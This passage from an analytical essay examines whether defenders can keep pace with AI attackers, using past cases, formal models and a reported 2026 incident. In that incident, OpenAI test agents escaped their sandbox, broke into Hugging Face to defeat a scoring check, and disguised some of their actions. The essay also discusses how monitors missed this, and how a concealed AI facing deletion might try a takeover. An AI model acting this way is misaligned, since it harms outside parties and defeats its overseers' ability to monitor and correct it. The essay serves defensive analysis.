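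OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

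OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had figured out how to produce the codes that prove an exercise solved, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked another company to get past this check, which, as far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built.

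OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own technical report gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Got onto the internet without permission during training | A team noticed some of this activity |
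| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal software service and scanned the network | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline and tightened access, then resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet through a different flaw | No response until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No response until July 19 |
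| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI recognized its role nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents first got onto the internet without permission. Even then, the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

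On June 27, the monitoring software raised an alert, and the staff correctly identified its source but misjudged how serious it was. A better classifier would not have fixed that mistake. The repairs of early July also failed to contain the agents, which found another way out a day after testing resumed.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have made a large difference. In its preliminary tests, the software and instructions from those products made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the exercise. A second AI that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained after it knew what to look for. They suggest the company already had much of the defense it needed but had not used it in its most dangerous tests.

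OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 4% of the total. Even a hundredfold reduction in attackers might not have been enough, because seven would have remained. Agents could share what they found, so one that got out could have shown many others how to do the same.

### Hugging Face's response

The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a language model that sorts security alerts. The security team cut the agents' network access on Monday, about two and a half days after they got in.

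noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarizes a later and more detailed account, which is less flattering to the defense. Several monitoring tools had picked up signs of the attack, but none of the alerts got a high enough priority, and nobody put them together while the attack was running. The security training organization SANS adds that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

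Combining the alerts could have given much stronger evidence of an attack than any single alert. Suppose the odds that an attack is under way are 1 to 100,000, and each warning sign is ten times as common during an attack as at other times. By Bayes' rule, one sign raises the odds to 1 to 10,000, still too low to justify calling a responder on a weekend, but five independent signs raise them to 1 to 1. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

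Hugging Face's intervention was only part of what ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons they could not determine, and the attack then wound down. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on July 11 and 3,892 on July 12, so activity had fallen by about half before the security team cut the agents off.

The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the exercises and their solutions. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The agents' goals limited the damage at least as much as the defense did. A ransomware gang with the same access would have tried to cause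 harm, but the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account and spoke to Fortune (2026).

noze's summary suggests that Hugging Face's systems were not hardened, although OpenAI describes them that way. The agents found previously unknown flaws, but their largest single gain in access came from an account that somebody had mistakenly given administrator rights. The other weaknesses noze emphasizes are also ordinary configuration errors. Hugging Face concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". An automated attacker can look for hundreds of ordinary weaknesses like Equifax's forgotten application in one night.

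### What the defenders' AI contributed

AI helped Hugging Face most in working out what had happened. Its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and identified which credentials the attackers had touched.

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. These false positives led the company to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it could run on its own machines. In his essay, Zuckerberg treats this as a success for open models. It was one, but Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, not to stop it. The company also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

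In the Hugging Face attack, the attackers ran an unreleased model from one of the richest AI developers, while the defender had to use an open-weight model. The argument from past defenses relies on defenders having better AI than attackers.

AI analysis also has limits. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, and they say the agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable. The attackers had also tried to corrupt the evidence, as spammers did at Yahoo by voting for their own mail. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

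One remedy that SANS recommends is planting fake passwords and fake servers, which requires no advanced AI. AI agents can't easily distinguish these decoys from real passwords and servers. As with spamtraps, honest users have no reason to touch the decoys, so an alert from one is rarely a false positive.

### Results on simulated networks

Two incidents are too few to show how often such attacks would succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this on simulated networks. Its main test, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

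Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the company test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. By May 2026, the best result was 6 of 10, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had managed 3 of 10. The leading model was also the first to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time could easily score either 3 or 6.

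The simulated networks have no defensive software or security staff responding to attacks, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the model's success rate on an undefended network and *q* the chance that defenders notice and stop it at any one step. If the steps are independent, its success rate on a defended network is

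*s* × (1 − *q*)³².

With *s* at 60% and *q* at 5%, the attack has about a 12% chance of success. Raising *q* to 10% lowers that to 2%, because a long attack gives even a mediocre defense many chances to stop it. However, *q* depends on someone acting on the alert, and at both OpenAI and Hugging Face some alerts got no timely response. An attacker who can easily try 20 networks would also expect about two successes at the 12% rate.

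When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, against a range of targets, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although its overall ability had increased sharply. This is good news for well-protected organizations, but it helps the many "trailing-edge" organizations that Murphy and Stone describe much less, because their systems are more like AISI's simulations than like a hardened target.

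### Giving defenders a head start

An AI that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, who can then fix them. AISI tried this on a copy of its own cloud systems. Every model it used found problems worth fixing, and AISI thinks almost any recent language model would help. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that defenders can gain from running a model at a larger scale, even when attackers have the same model. Defenders know where their systems are and can search them without hiding.

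Defenders gain more from a strong model if they get it before attackers do. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model and launched a program worth over $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI's Daybreak program also aims to give defenders the use of its models' cyber abilities. These programs are meant to let software makers fix their products before attackers have comparable AI.

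Skeptics quoted by Epoch AI think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence because it could mean that the models are less dangerous than their test scores suggest, that safeguards and repairs worked, or that attackers need time to learn to use a new tool.

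The Hugging Face incident also led to some repairs. OpenAI's agents had discovered several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the internal software service they took over. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and helped check the patches, so other companies that use the software could benefit. It reported the first flaw on July 6, a day after discovering that the agents had taken control of the service. That was impressively quick, but the report didn't address the next flaw, which the agents were using by July 8.

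### How long is the lead?

A head start helps defenders only until attackers catch up. The *capability lead* is the time between when the strongest AI system gains an ability and when weaker actors get it. Open-weight models are a convenient way to measure this lead because weaker actors can always get them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. The open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI also cites outside data on general AI abilities, which put the gap at four to eight months and show that it has narrowed over two years. The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run, and that AISI warns defenders will have less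 time to prepare.

A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test measured how far a model could get in exploiting each of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 was far behind, though it beat GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objection.

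These findings are compatible because the strongest models improve so fast. AISI says the length of the cyber tasks they can complete has been doubling within months. If it doubles every four months, a model four months behind can handle tasks half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 30% as long.

The measured lead applies only to attackers who must rely on open-weight models. GTG-1002 used a commercial model that its victims could also have bought, so it was not behind them. OpenAI's agents were ahead of everyone outside the company.

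Where the lead does apply, defenders have to complete three tasks before it runs out. Somebody must find the flaw, the software maker must write and test a patch, and the users must install it. Suppose that finding a flaw with a new model takes 45 days and the patch takes another 30. The time left for users to install it is then

lead − 75 days.

| Capability lead | Days left to install the patch |
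|---|---|
| 10 months | about 225 |
| 7 months | about 135 |
| 4 months | about 45 |

A company that installs updates within two weeks is safe from this flaw in all three cases, but most British businesses had no policy of doing so. WannaCry infected computers whose owners had not installed a patch that had been available for two months. That delay would be short enough with a seven-month lead but too long with a four-month one. Equifax left its forgotten application unpatched for about four months. Giving software makers access to a model before its public release adds to the time available, but only if the people who run old systems install the resulting updates.

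## What the successful defenses had in common

In nearly all of these cases, defenders had far more money than their attackers, and most had good classifiers. The results still ranged from usable inboxes to ransom payments that nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. Seven other conditions might explain the difference:

1. Attacks have to pass through a chokepoint that the defender controls.
2. Attacks are frequent and the defender soon learns which items were attacks, so it gets plenty of fresh labeled examples.
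3. A missed attack does little harm, and somebody can undo it.
4. Attackers stop when an attack no longer makes a profit.
5. The defender bears the losses from attacks it misses.
6. Defenders pool their data.
7. The classifier has help from outside, such as police, banks or safer design.

| Condition | Spam | Mass worms | Card fraud | Fake accounts | Ransomware | Authorized payment fraud | Scam ads |
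|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Many labeled examples, soon | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Small, reversible harm per miss | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attackers stop when unprofitable | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defender bears the losses | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
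| Pooled data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Help from outside the classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Harm contained?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

These entries are judgments, and some are debatable. Microsoft counts as controlling a chokepoint for worms because it could change the firewall settings on hundreds of millions of PCs. Ransomware victims run their own defenses and bear much of the loss, but their customers and suppliers bear some of it too. British banks have had to refund most scam victims since 2024, while an American firm that pays a fake invoice usually loses the money.

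Spam, mass worms and card fraud are the three well-contained threats. In all three, attacks passed through a chokepoint, defenders pooled data, and many other measures supported the classifier. Ransomware has no such chokepoint and yields few labeled examples, and one miss can cost millions of dollars. Defenses against scam ads have failed even though Meta has the chokepoint, the data and a steady supply of user reports. Meta earns money from the ads, while the victims bear the losses.

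Ransomware gangs want money as much as spammers do, so the profit motive doesn't distinguish the successful defenses from the failed ones. It helps defenders only if they can push the attackers' success rate below break-even, which is much harder when one success brings in $150,000. Low harm from each missed attack does distinguish the successes well, but this is partly true by definition, since containing a threat means keeping total harm low. Outside help also distinguishes them, though anyone who knows that a defense worked will be inclined to rate the help it had as substantial.

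### How little seven cases can prove

Seven conditions that each either hold or fail can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only seven cases, so some conditions may match the results by luck. Fake accounts had a mixed result, which leaves six cases to match. If a condition had no effect and held in each of those cases with a probability of one half, it would match all six results one time in 64. With seven such conditions, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 10%. The real risk is higher, because anyone who picks conditions after seeing the results will tend to pick ones that match.

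The cases also affected one another. If better card security pushed some criminals toward scams, the success against card fraud contributed to the failure against authorized fraud.

Comparisons within one industry are more convincing because fewer other things differ. Card fraud is far more common online than in shops, although the same banks handle both, and Meta did better against fake accounts than against the ads that brought it revenue. In the early 1990s, American banks had to pay for cash-machine fraud, while British banks could often make their customers pay. The two countries' banks used similar technology, but the British banks had more fraud per person, according to Moore in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*.

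British banks had also spent more on security. In *Security Economics*, Ross Anderson, the computer scientist who made the comparison, credits the economist Hal Varian with a possible explanation. British banks were shielded from the losses, so they became careless, which led to an epidemic of fraud. The extra spending may have been partly a response to the fraud, so it wasn't necessarily useless, but the comparison shows that a defender can spend more than its peers and do worse.

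Moore and Anderson (2011) generalize this into a rule that systems tend to fail when the people who protect them aren't the ones who suffer from the failure. Moore experienced this himself in April 2024, when he paid a scammer $789.99 through PayPal and reported it the next evening. PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had authorized the payment. His bank completed the transfer more than a day after that, so a quick warning to the bank could probably have saved the money.

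Moore also tests the rule on FBI complaint data. In 2023, Americans reported $628 million of losses to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud and phishing. They reported $11.5 billion for crimes where the victim usually pays, such as investment scams and business email compromise. But FBI complaints leave out most card fraud, and using the Nilson Report's much larger estimate of card fraud could reverse the comparison.

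The trend in Moore's data is somewhat better evidence. Between 2021 and 2023, reported losses fell by 31% where intermediaries were liable and rose by 72% where they weren't. Moore thinks criminals moved to crimes that banks had less reason to fight. But most of the increase came from investment scams, and easier cryptocurrency payments could also have contributed to the increase.

### Was outspending the cause?

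Card fraud is among the best-contained threats but has the lowest ratio of defense spending to losses, which suggests that defenders didn't succeed by outspending attackers. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) put worldwide card fraud at about $9.2 billion a year and banks' and merchants' spending on defenses against it at $2.4 billion. Elsewhere, the researchers give $7 billion for all anti-fraud measures by banks and retailers, which is still less than the losses. These numbers are rough because the researchers scaled up British figures by assuming that Britain is 5% of the world economy.

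Defenders spent far more than spammers earned. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost over $1 billion. If other spammers earned as much per message, defenders spent about $120 for every dollar spammers earned, a ratio several times higher than Rao and Reiley's figures imply. The ratio for ransomware is also at least in the tens. High ratios have therefore accompanied both good and bad results, and a low ratio has accompanied a good one.

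Anderson and colleagues consider a high ratio of defense spending to losses a sign of waste. Clayton (2020), who worked on the study, summarizes its findings as roughly $100 per person spent on defense against 10 cents lost to crimes that exist only because of computers. The researchers want less spent on products such as antivirus software, which cost $3.4 billion a year, and more on policing cybercrime, which cost $400 million. They argue that a few gangs carry out many of the attacks, so arresting them would prevent more crime than selling everyone another security product.

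This argument has a gap, since losses to these crimes might be low because people bought the products. Seizing criminals' equipment may also achieve little without arrests. Anderson and colleagues report that a criminal could pay $130 to have malware installed on 1,000 American PCs, so a gang could rebuild a botnet cheaply. Still, Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that the group found much the same pattern when it repeated the study seven years later, even though smartphones and cloud services had changed how people used computers.

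A defender can also spend little because attacks are already too expensive. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who then decides whether to attack. When attacks are very cheap, the defender should spend extra only on responding to break-ins. When they cost somewhat more, it should also pay to find flaws before attackers do. Once attacks cost enough, the defender's basic defenses deter attackers, and it should spend nothing extra.

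Money still mattered in the historical cases, since a poor company could not have run Gmail's filters or Visa's network. But the evidence doesn't support a rule that the richer side wins.

### Why the level of investment matters

The *offense-defense balance* is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. People often treat it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack offsets $1 million of defense, $6 million offsets $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. They describe a conflict with a *contest success function*,

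expected success of the attack = *F*(*A*, *D*),

where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's.

A border wall is an example of why the ratio can change. If the defender can afford to wall off only half the border, the attacker walks around the wall. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so it buys much more than twice the protection. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940.

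Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender each search for them. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, with neither number above *N*, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal investment, the results are:

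| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender invest little in searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching helps the attacker. As investment grows, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker few to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the attacker concentrates his forces on thinly held points until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line.

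The formula also shows how little a defender can achieve by outspending the attacker. If the attacker finds 10 of the 100 flaws and the defender finds 20, the attacker can expect to have 8 left to use. Even if the defender finds 90, the attacker can expect to have one left, and one may be enough. The defender's protection depends on the share of all flaws it has found, however much or little the attacker spends.

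The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns and related discoveries don't change the basic pattern. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits. In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defender has found it, but attackers hit Equifax and the victims of WannaCry through flaws that already had patches.

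As both sides invest more, defense eventually gains the advantage only if the defender has the resources to cover every point of attack and full coverage stops attacks. Missile defense probably doesn't meet both conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, 2 of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the ship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors.

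This helps explain why chokepoints were so valuable in the historical cases. A mail server checks every message and a card network scores every payment, so the defender covers all the points of attack at once, but no one can do this for every hospital's network. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other deception to future work, so their model doesn't cover scams.

They expect AI that finds software flaws to help attackers at first and defenders later, unless AI tools tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner. Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, was more optimistic about defense because it depends more than attack on slow human work that AI could take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats how to tilt the balance toward defense as an open question.

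### Pooling warnings

A large organization has many points of attack, including email, laptops and cloud accounts, and a warning about one may help to protect the others. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models how much this matters. In his most cautious case, the organization can analyze only a fixed number of warnings, divided evenly among its *N* points of attack. The attacker's advantage is then proportional to

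*N* / [1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)],

where *γ* is the degree to which a warning about one point helps at the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 100 points of attack, this comes to 100 if warnings stay separate and 1 if the defender combines them fully. If *γ* is only 0.1, it is about 9, so even a little pooling removes most of the attacker's advantage. At Hugging Face, several tools detected signs of the intrusion, but nobody combined them in time.

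Bono argues that companies spend too much on their own protection, which partly diverts attackers to someone else, and too little on sharing warnings, which helps everyone. He doesn't derive this argument from the model, which also leaves out the cost of sharing. He also doesn't expect sharing to make every attacker give up. A state that badly wants to get into a particular network will switch to simpler attacks that set off fewer related warnings.

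### How layers multiply

A defender who can't make any single defense reliable can use several, so that an attack must pass all of them. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, worked out how well this holds up against AI that can make huge numbers of varied attempts. He published the model as *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) and revised it in a 2026 workshop version. If each of *n* layers lets through a share *p* of attempts, and the layers and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *N* attempts is

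*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

Suppose an attacker makes a million attempts and each has a 10% chance of passing each layer of defense. With six layers, one attempt in a million gets through on average, and the chance of at least one breach is 63%. A seventh layer cuts that chance to 10%, and an eighth to 1%. With eight layers, the attacker would need 100 million attempts to get back to 63%. Because two more layers offset a hundredfold increase in attempts, Lohn thinks defenders could keep up with exponential growth in attempts by adding layers.

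Lohn's measure is much stricter than containment. By his standard, Gmail fails every day because some spam always gets through. His model is more useful for threats where a single breach is a disaster. It also helps explain why high volumes of attacks did so little damage in the past. A million copies of one worm count as roughly one attempt, because a defense that stops one copy will usually stop them all.

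Adding layers also blocks more legitimate activity. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of it, eight together block about 8%. Some layers are there to delay an intruder until someone notices him. If attackers get through each of these twice as fast and detection doesn't speed up, the defender needs twice as many to keep each attack's chance of success the same.

The result changes a lot if attackers learn. Lohn considers an attacker who, once past a layer, can always pass it again. With a 10% chance per try, he fails nine times on average before he gets past each layer, or 72 times for all eight. The defender's main hope is to catch him before he gets through. If each failure carries a 5% chance of detection, he has about a 2.5% chance of finishing unnoticed, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of 100 such attackers succeeds. Doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces that 92% to 5%.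 Lohn assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching someone, and that attackers don't share what they learn, although OpenAI's agents did.

Independence between the layers is the most fragile assumption. Suppose one attempt in a million finds a flaw that opens every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator password. The chances of a breach in a million attempts become:

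| Layers | Independent layers | Layers with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 86% |
| 7 | 10% | 67% |
| 8 | 1% | 64% |
| 20 | nearly 0% | 63% |

Adding layers beyond the eighth gains the defender almost nothing until somebody fixes the flaw they all share. Real layers often share flaws. They may run on the same operating system, trust the same administrator account, or use classifiers trained on the same data, which disguised malware can fool in the same way. Pooling data can make this worse if it leads many organizations to rely on one vendor's product, as the companies hit by the CrowdStrike outage did.

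## Where the comparison fails for capable, adaptive AI

A good spam filter's error rate would be intolerable if each miss could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the filter misses 0.2% to 0.3% of spam, a rate between Google's claim for Gmail (under 0.1%) and Rao and Reiley's guess (1.2%). Of 10,000 spam messages, 20 to 30 reach an inbox, and users delete them. Suppose instead that each of 10,000 attempts could release a dangerous pathogen. If the attempts are independent, as in Lohn's model of layered defenses, keeping the chance of any success below 1% requires a miss rate of about one in a million, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times stricter than the spam filter's. A classifier can hardly reach that rate by lowering its threshold, because it would block far too much harmless activity.

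The gap shrinks if there are few serious attempts. A miss rate of 0.01% is enough for 100 attempts, and 0.1% is enough for ten. The 0.1% rate is only two or three times stricter than the spam filter's. Attempts at mass killing have been rare so far, so AI could do a lot of damage by increasing the number of people able to try.

Attackers also have to complete more than one step. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. The first list includes the claim that attackers need to succeed only once, and the second that they must get through all the defenses. Both can be true, since an intruder needs only one way in but may then have to complete dozens of steps. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense in cyber conflict.

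Some defenses don't depend on recognizing attacks. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that AI suits attackers better than defenders, because attackers can tolerate its errors and try a failed attack on another system, while defenders need reliability. It also recommends designs that rule out whole classes of flaws. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory assigned to it. Such a design can nearly eliminate one kind of attack without a classifier, as the chip on a payment card does.

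Strong defenses in one field don't help against an attacker who can choose another. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) calls this a "single domain theorem": if AI can take over by winning in one field, such as hacking or biology, then losing that field means losing everything. This is true almost by definition, but it affects how defenders should spend money. If they have a 99% chance of holding each of three fields and a 50% chance of holding a fourth, their chance of holding all four is under 49%. Perfect defenses in the three strong fields would raise that only to 50%.

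### Learning without examples

Mellon Bank's neural network and Gmail's filters learned from huge numbers of past attacks. Defenders have no such examples for a type of catastrophe that has never happened, and the first one may do too much damage for them to benefit from what they learn.

The lack of examples also makes a defense hard to test. If a defense stops all of *n* realistic test attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a filter's miss rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 tests without a miss, and showing that a defense's is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

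Defenders can make their own examples, at least in computer security. Lohn points out that useful data can come from experiments and from AI systems that practice against each other. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for this in its title. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attack each other's systems while keeping their own running, and finds that attackers don't necessarily have the advantage when both sides work under the same constraints. The paper acknowledges that these contests leave out practical delays, such as a hospital taking months to install a patch.

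Practice also carries risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for finding software flaws may also help attackers. In biology, nobody can rehearse a pandemic thousands of times to see which defenses work, and a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

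### Attackers who don't need a profit

Spammers quit when their success rate falls below break-even, but attackers who aren't seeking profit have no such threshold. Examples include terrorists and OpenAI's agents, which were trying to get a passing score. Such attackers still have limited means. Lohn describes cyberterrorists as potentially well funded but historically not very skilled. The difficulty of an attack has therefore protected potential victims even when its cost didn't, but capable AI would weaken that protection.

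Deterrence may still work on an AI system that has something to lose. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In its darker ending, the dominant AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin replies that a high probability of such an attack partly failing could discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position, so defenders don't need to be sure of stopping it.

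A simple calculation shows when that would work. Let *W* be the value the AI places on winning, *F* the value it places on a failed attack, and *S* the value of leaving things as they are. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success exceeds

(*S* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

If *W* is 100, *F* is 0 and *S* is 60, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. Defenders who cut its chances from 90% to 50% would deter it, even though half of all attacks would still succeed. But if the AI expects its developer to delete it next month, *S* is close to *F*, and almost any chance is worth taking. Barten and Martin make the same point about models that know they will soon be replaced. They add that an AI might misjudge its chances, so a defense that should deter it might not.

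### Attackers that learn and hide

Spammers, malware authors and fraudsters adapted to defenses, but people had to devise most of the new tricks. An AI system could test a defense, work out why an attack failed and try again many times a day. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that most current safeguards are fixed limits on a model's training data, its outputs or who may use it. Each relies on assumptions about what attackers can do, which become less reliable as AI agents improve.

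Defenders can't experiment as freely as attackers. *Organizational Adaptation to Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of earlier research, notes that defenders have to comply with regulations, explain their systems' decisions and keep false positives low. It also says that large organizations may build AI as good as the attackers' or better.

The best reply is that testing a defense can expose the attacker, as it does with card networks and cloud antivirus services. Lohn lists several advantages for defenders, including that they design their own networks and can watch them, while an attack takes time.

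Detection based on past behavior works less well against an AI that behaves normally until it is ready to attack, because a classifier trained on that behavior would have learned only that the AI was harmless. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses this problem in his 2022 introductory essay *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* People may not know they are in a fight with a single AI, even if humanity could be expected to win an open one. Byrnes compares this with Stalin, who would have lost to all other Russians combined but never had to fight them all at once.

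A hidden system must eventually act to gain power, and its actions can leave traces. In an example invented by Barten and Martin, an AI passes every safety test and then starts copying itself to other companies' machines. Network monitors notice the unusual traffic, and people shut the AI down. The example shows how a second layer of defense could catch what the first missed, but not how likely that is, because Barten and Martin decided that the monitors would notice and that people would respond. In June 2026, an alert went off during a test at OpenAI, and staff let the test continue.

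### When a lead in AI stops helping

Many of these problems would be manageable if defenders always had much better AI. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a lead can last even as powerful AI gets cheaper. They model an AI's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on computing power for training:

performance = *f*ₜ(investment),

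where *f*ₜ rises over time as chips and training methods improve. This has two consequences. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead as others reach their old level.

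In an invented example, performance rises by one point whenever investment or efficiency grows tenfold. The defender spends $1 billion and scores 9, while the attacker spends $1 million and scores 6.

| Gain in efficiency | Attacker | Defender, no ceiling | Defender, ceiling at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 times | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 times | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 9 | 12 | 10 |
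| 10,000 times | 10 | 13 | 10 |

A *performance ceiling* is a level beyond which better AI is impossible or no longer useful for the task. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so there is little left to gain. If the ceiling is at 10 points, an attacker who would otherwise stay three points behind the defender forever eventually catches up.

Even if performance has no ceiling, a defender's lead may not be enough. Suppose that designing a certain pathogen takes a score of 8. The attacker reaches that score after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, and the defender's score of 11 helps only if the defender's model can produce a cure or some other protection. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In such an *offense-dominant* field,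 the lead gives defenders time to prepare but no lasting protection.

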